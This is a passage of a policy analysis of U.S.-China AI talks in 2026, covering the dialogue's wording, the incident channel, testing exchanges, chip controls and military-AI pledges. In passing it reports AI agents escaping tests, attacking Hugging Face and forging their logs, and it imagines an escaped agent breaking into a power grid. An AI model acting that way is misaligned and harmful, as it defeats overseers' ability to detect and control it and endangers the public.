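| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
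| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement; the text uses "AI" |

The two governments' wording is so similar that officials probably negotiated it together, with each government using its own name for the technology. The small difference over the date turned out to matter more than the name. The Chinese wording required an exchange in November, while the American wording allowed an earlier one.

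According to the White House, Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry didn't use the term the next day. The two governments therefore don't share the most basic word in their agreement, although a shared vocabulary is the lowest step on the scale. This needn't cause practical problems as long as both names refer to the same systems. A disagreement about the meaning of "incident" would be much more serious.

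Neither text mentions loss of control or superintelligence in the strict sense. The word "risks" could include both, or it could mean only cyberattacks. The Chinese ministry listed the dialogue seventh among eight results.

The Chinese text also includes a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, to be concluded "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

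The Trump administration quickly set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). His objection doesn't rule out a deal between the two countries, but China prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations and in its new World AI Cooperation Organization. The bilateral dialogue may therefore be one of the few places where both governments are willing to negotiate.

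### What would happen on the line?

The channel's value depends on what counts as an incident, which neither text defines, and on what the two sides would tell each other, which Berkowitz notes is also unclear.

Suppose that an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an attack from American servers and can't tell whether somebody ordered it. A message from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if several things go right:

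1. The developer notices that its agent has escaped.
2. It tells the US government promptly.
3. The government is willing to admit to a rival that an American company has lost control of a system.
4. Beijing believes the message.

The summer's incidents show how the first step could fail, because Chen describes groups of agents that can act undetected for months. They also show why the fourth step is difficult. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so Beijing would want technical evidence, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had forged their logs.

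Bessent's proposed threshold for using the channel, a threat to national security, would exclude trivial faults. It might also exclude the warnings most relevant to loss of control, such as a new model's failed attempt to copy itself. If the channel covers only serious harm, governments will use it to manage accidents but learn much less about preventing them.

Some journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but experience with China suggests that such a line can be of little use. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

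Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such forums last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. However, China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. An AI channel could be suspended in the same way, during the kind of crisis when it would be most valuable.

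### Testing methods and chips

Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to tell each other how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement "firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

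An exchange of testing methods would be the third step on the scale, above an incident channel. It would also address the fear of losing control better than an incident channel, because tests can reveal a model's tendency to deceive its supervisors before anyone releases it. But Bessent was describing what he expected, and neither government has published a joint text on testing. He said the two countries were still establishing the dialogue, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026).

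A serious exchange would be awkward for Washington because its experts might have to show Chinese officials material that the government keeps from Americans. In early September, the government hadn't released the criteria for its voluntary reviews of new models. The two countries' testing bodies also differ, since China's counterpart to CAISI did no testing itself, at least in 2025.

Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. Leading Chinese laboratories had relied on such data centres to train their best models, so the measures could slow the laboratories considerably.

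Bessent later defended the policy, saying that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Trump administration was thus offering to help China test its models for safety while making it harder for China to build them. American officials may see no contradiction, since making Chinese models safer and making them weaker would both reduce the danger to the United States. Chinese officials who already suspect that talk of safety is a way to hold their country back now have another reason to think so.

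Yet the restrictions didn't stop the leaders from meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The two governments can evidently keep talking through a new dispute about chips, at least for a few days. That would be harder if the talks turned to limits on computing power.

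### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

Xi's remark is some of the best evidence that the two governments now discuss loss of control. He raised the danger with the US president rather than merely warning about it at a conference. Bessent had used similar language nine days earlier. But neither man described what might escape human control or how, and both remarks could refer mainly to weapons.

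Bessent used the idea that way the next day, when he announced the meeting's most specific result on AI. He said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions".

The Shenzhen understanding goes further than the Lima pledge because it isn't confined to nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments announced the Lima pledge, whereas the account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from one American official, and Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention it. Bessent also described it in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then only major operations. The second version is much narrower, and would presumably allow a drone to choose its own targets in a battle that a general had ordered.

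Even the broader version would be open to dispute, because a person could count as "involved" by approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds. The understanding would usefully reduce the risk that software starts a war, but it wouldn't stop either country from building a superintelligence or do much about a system that escaped from a civilian laboratory.

### Did the dialogue meet?

It isn't clear whether the dialogue held the exchange planned for November. Neither Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters account of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Yonhap wrote in September that the "next exchange" seemed to refer to the presidents' meeting. If so, both governments could say they had met the deadline. But the presidents' meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left no time for a technical discussion of AI.

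The leaders created the new Board of Trade in May, and by September it had agreed on the outline of tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Officials held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November. Nobody has announced comparable details for the AI dialogue, which both governments had also been discussing since May.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is mostly about trade. Officials still have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced a new commitment on AI for the summit.

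### What brought the governments to the table?

The trade truce gave the two governments an opportunity to discuss AI by allowing the presidents to plan four meetings in 2026. It also explains why Bessent and He, who handle economic policy, ended up discussing the subject. But the truce can't fully explain the talks. The Busan meeting in 2025 produced a truce without an AI dialogue, and officials looking for an easy success could have chosen a less contentious subject. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, thought agricultural trade was much easier to advance than AI.

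Models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks better explains the subject of the talks. Anthropic released Mythos in April, a month before the leaders agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue, and American officials focused their plans for September on AI-directed attacks.

In May the two sides agreed only to talk, but by September they had added a channel for incidents. The summer's incidents, which came after the May agreement, may explain the addition. Experts from both countries had already discussed early warning and crisis coordination in Shanghai in 2025, but the attack on Hugging Face probably made the idea more urgent. Chen quotes Singer as saying that both sides wanted to be able to "manage a cross-border crisis effectively".

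Officials said much less to suggest a shared ambition to build superintelligence. Guo called the two countries "leading AI powers" and Bessent ranked them first and second, so both thought the countries' strength in AI gave them a reason to talk. But countries can be strong in AI without sharing that ambition. Even if both wanted AI only for their factories and offices, they could still have models capable of dangerous cyberattacks, and they would still want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack.

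The ambition to build very general AI contributed indirectly to the talks. The companies that built the most dangerous models shared this ambition, and their agents broke out of tests partly because they had become so capable. The same ambition also limited what the governments would accept. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November Bessent gave the American lead as a reason for chip restrictions. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

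Private conversations may have gone further than public statements. On the available evidence, though, the governments agreed to talk because they feared attacks and misunderstandings, and because they were already meeting about trade.

### How far the agreements go

The table places each result on the scale of agreements, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Result | Kind of agreement | State |
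|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks (May 2024) | Exchange of views, below a shared vocabulary | Ended with the Biden administration |
| Lima pledge (November 2024) | Red line on nuclear decisions | Announced by both governments; no verification |
| SI Dialogue (September 2026) | Exchange of views, with no agreed name | Announced by both; no separate session confirmed |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Incident channel | Announced by both; no public rules for its use |
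| Testing practices (November 2026) | Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent; no joint text |
| Human involvement in major military action (November 2026) | Red line on military use | Announced by Bessent; absent from Xinhua's report |

The results in the upper part of the scale concern military decisions, about which each government can make promises without slowing its AI companies. Nothing in the table limits how capable a model may become, how much computing power a company may use to train it, or whether AI may improve itself without human approval.

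There are also no public thresholds for when officials should send an alert. Neither government has named a permanent staff for the dialogue, even though the Geneva talks showed how easily a dialogue can end when the people running it leave. Nobody has explained how companies would pass what they know to their governments, which may otherwise have nothing to report.

Several developments would show that the talks were going further:

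- **Rules for alerts.** The governments could publish a list of incidents that require a message, including a model's escape from a test even if it does no damage. They could also rehearse an alert before they needed one.
- **Shared tests.** Experts could run the same test for deception or self-copying on an American and a Chinese model and compare the results.
- **A costly decision.** One government could delay a model because of a danger found in such a test, and the other could do the same with a comparable model. This would be the first good evidence that recognising a danger together had led them to restrain their own companies.

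The trade truce will provide an earlier test. If the truce lapses in January and the two governments keep exchanging information about AI, they must value the dialogue for its own sake. If the dialogue stops when the tariffs return, it was probably a by-product of the trade talks.
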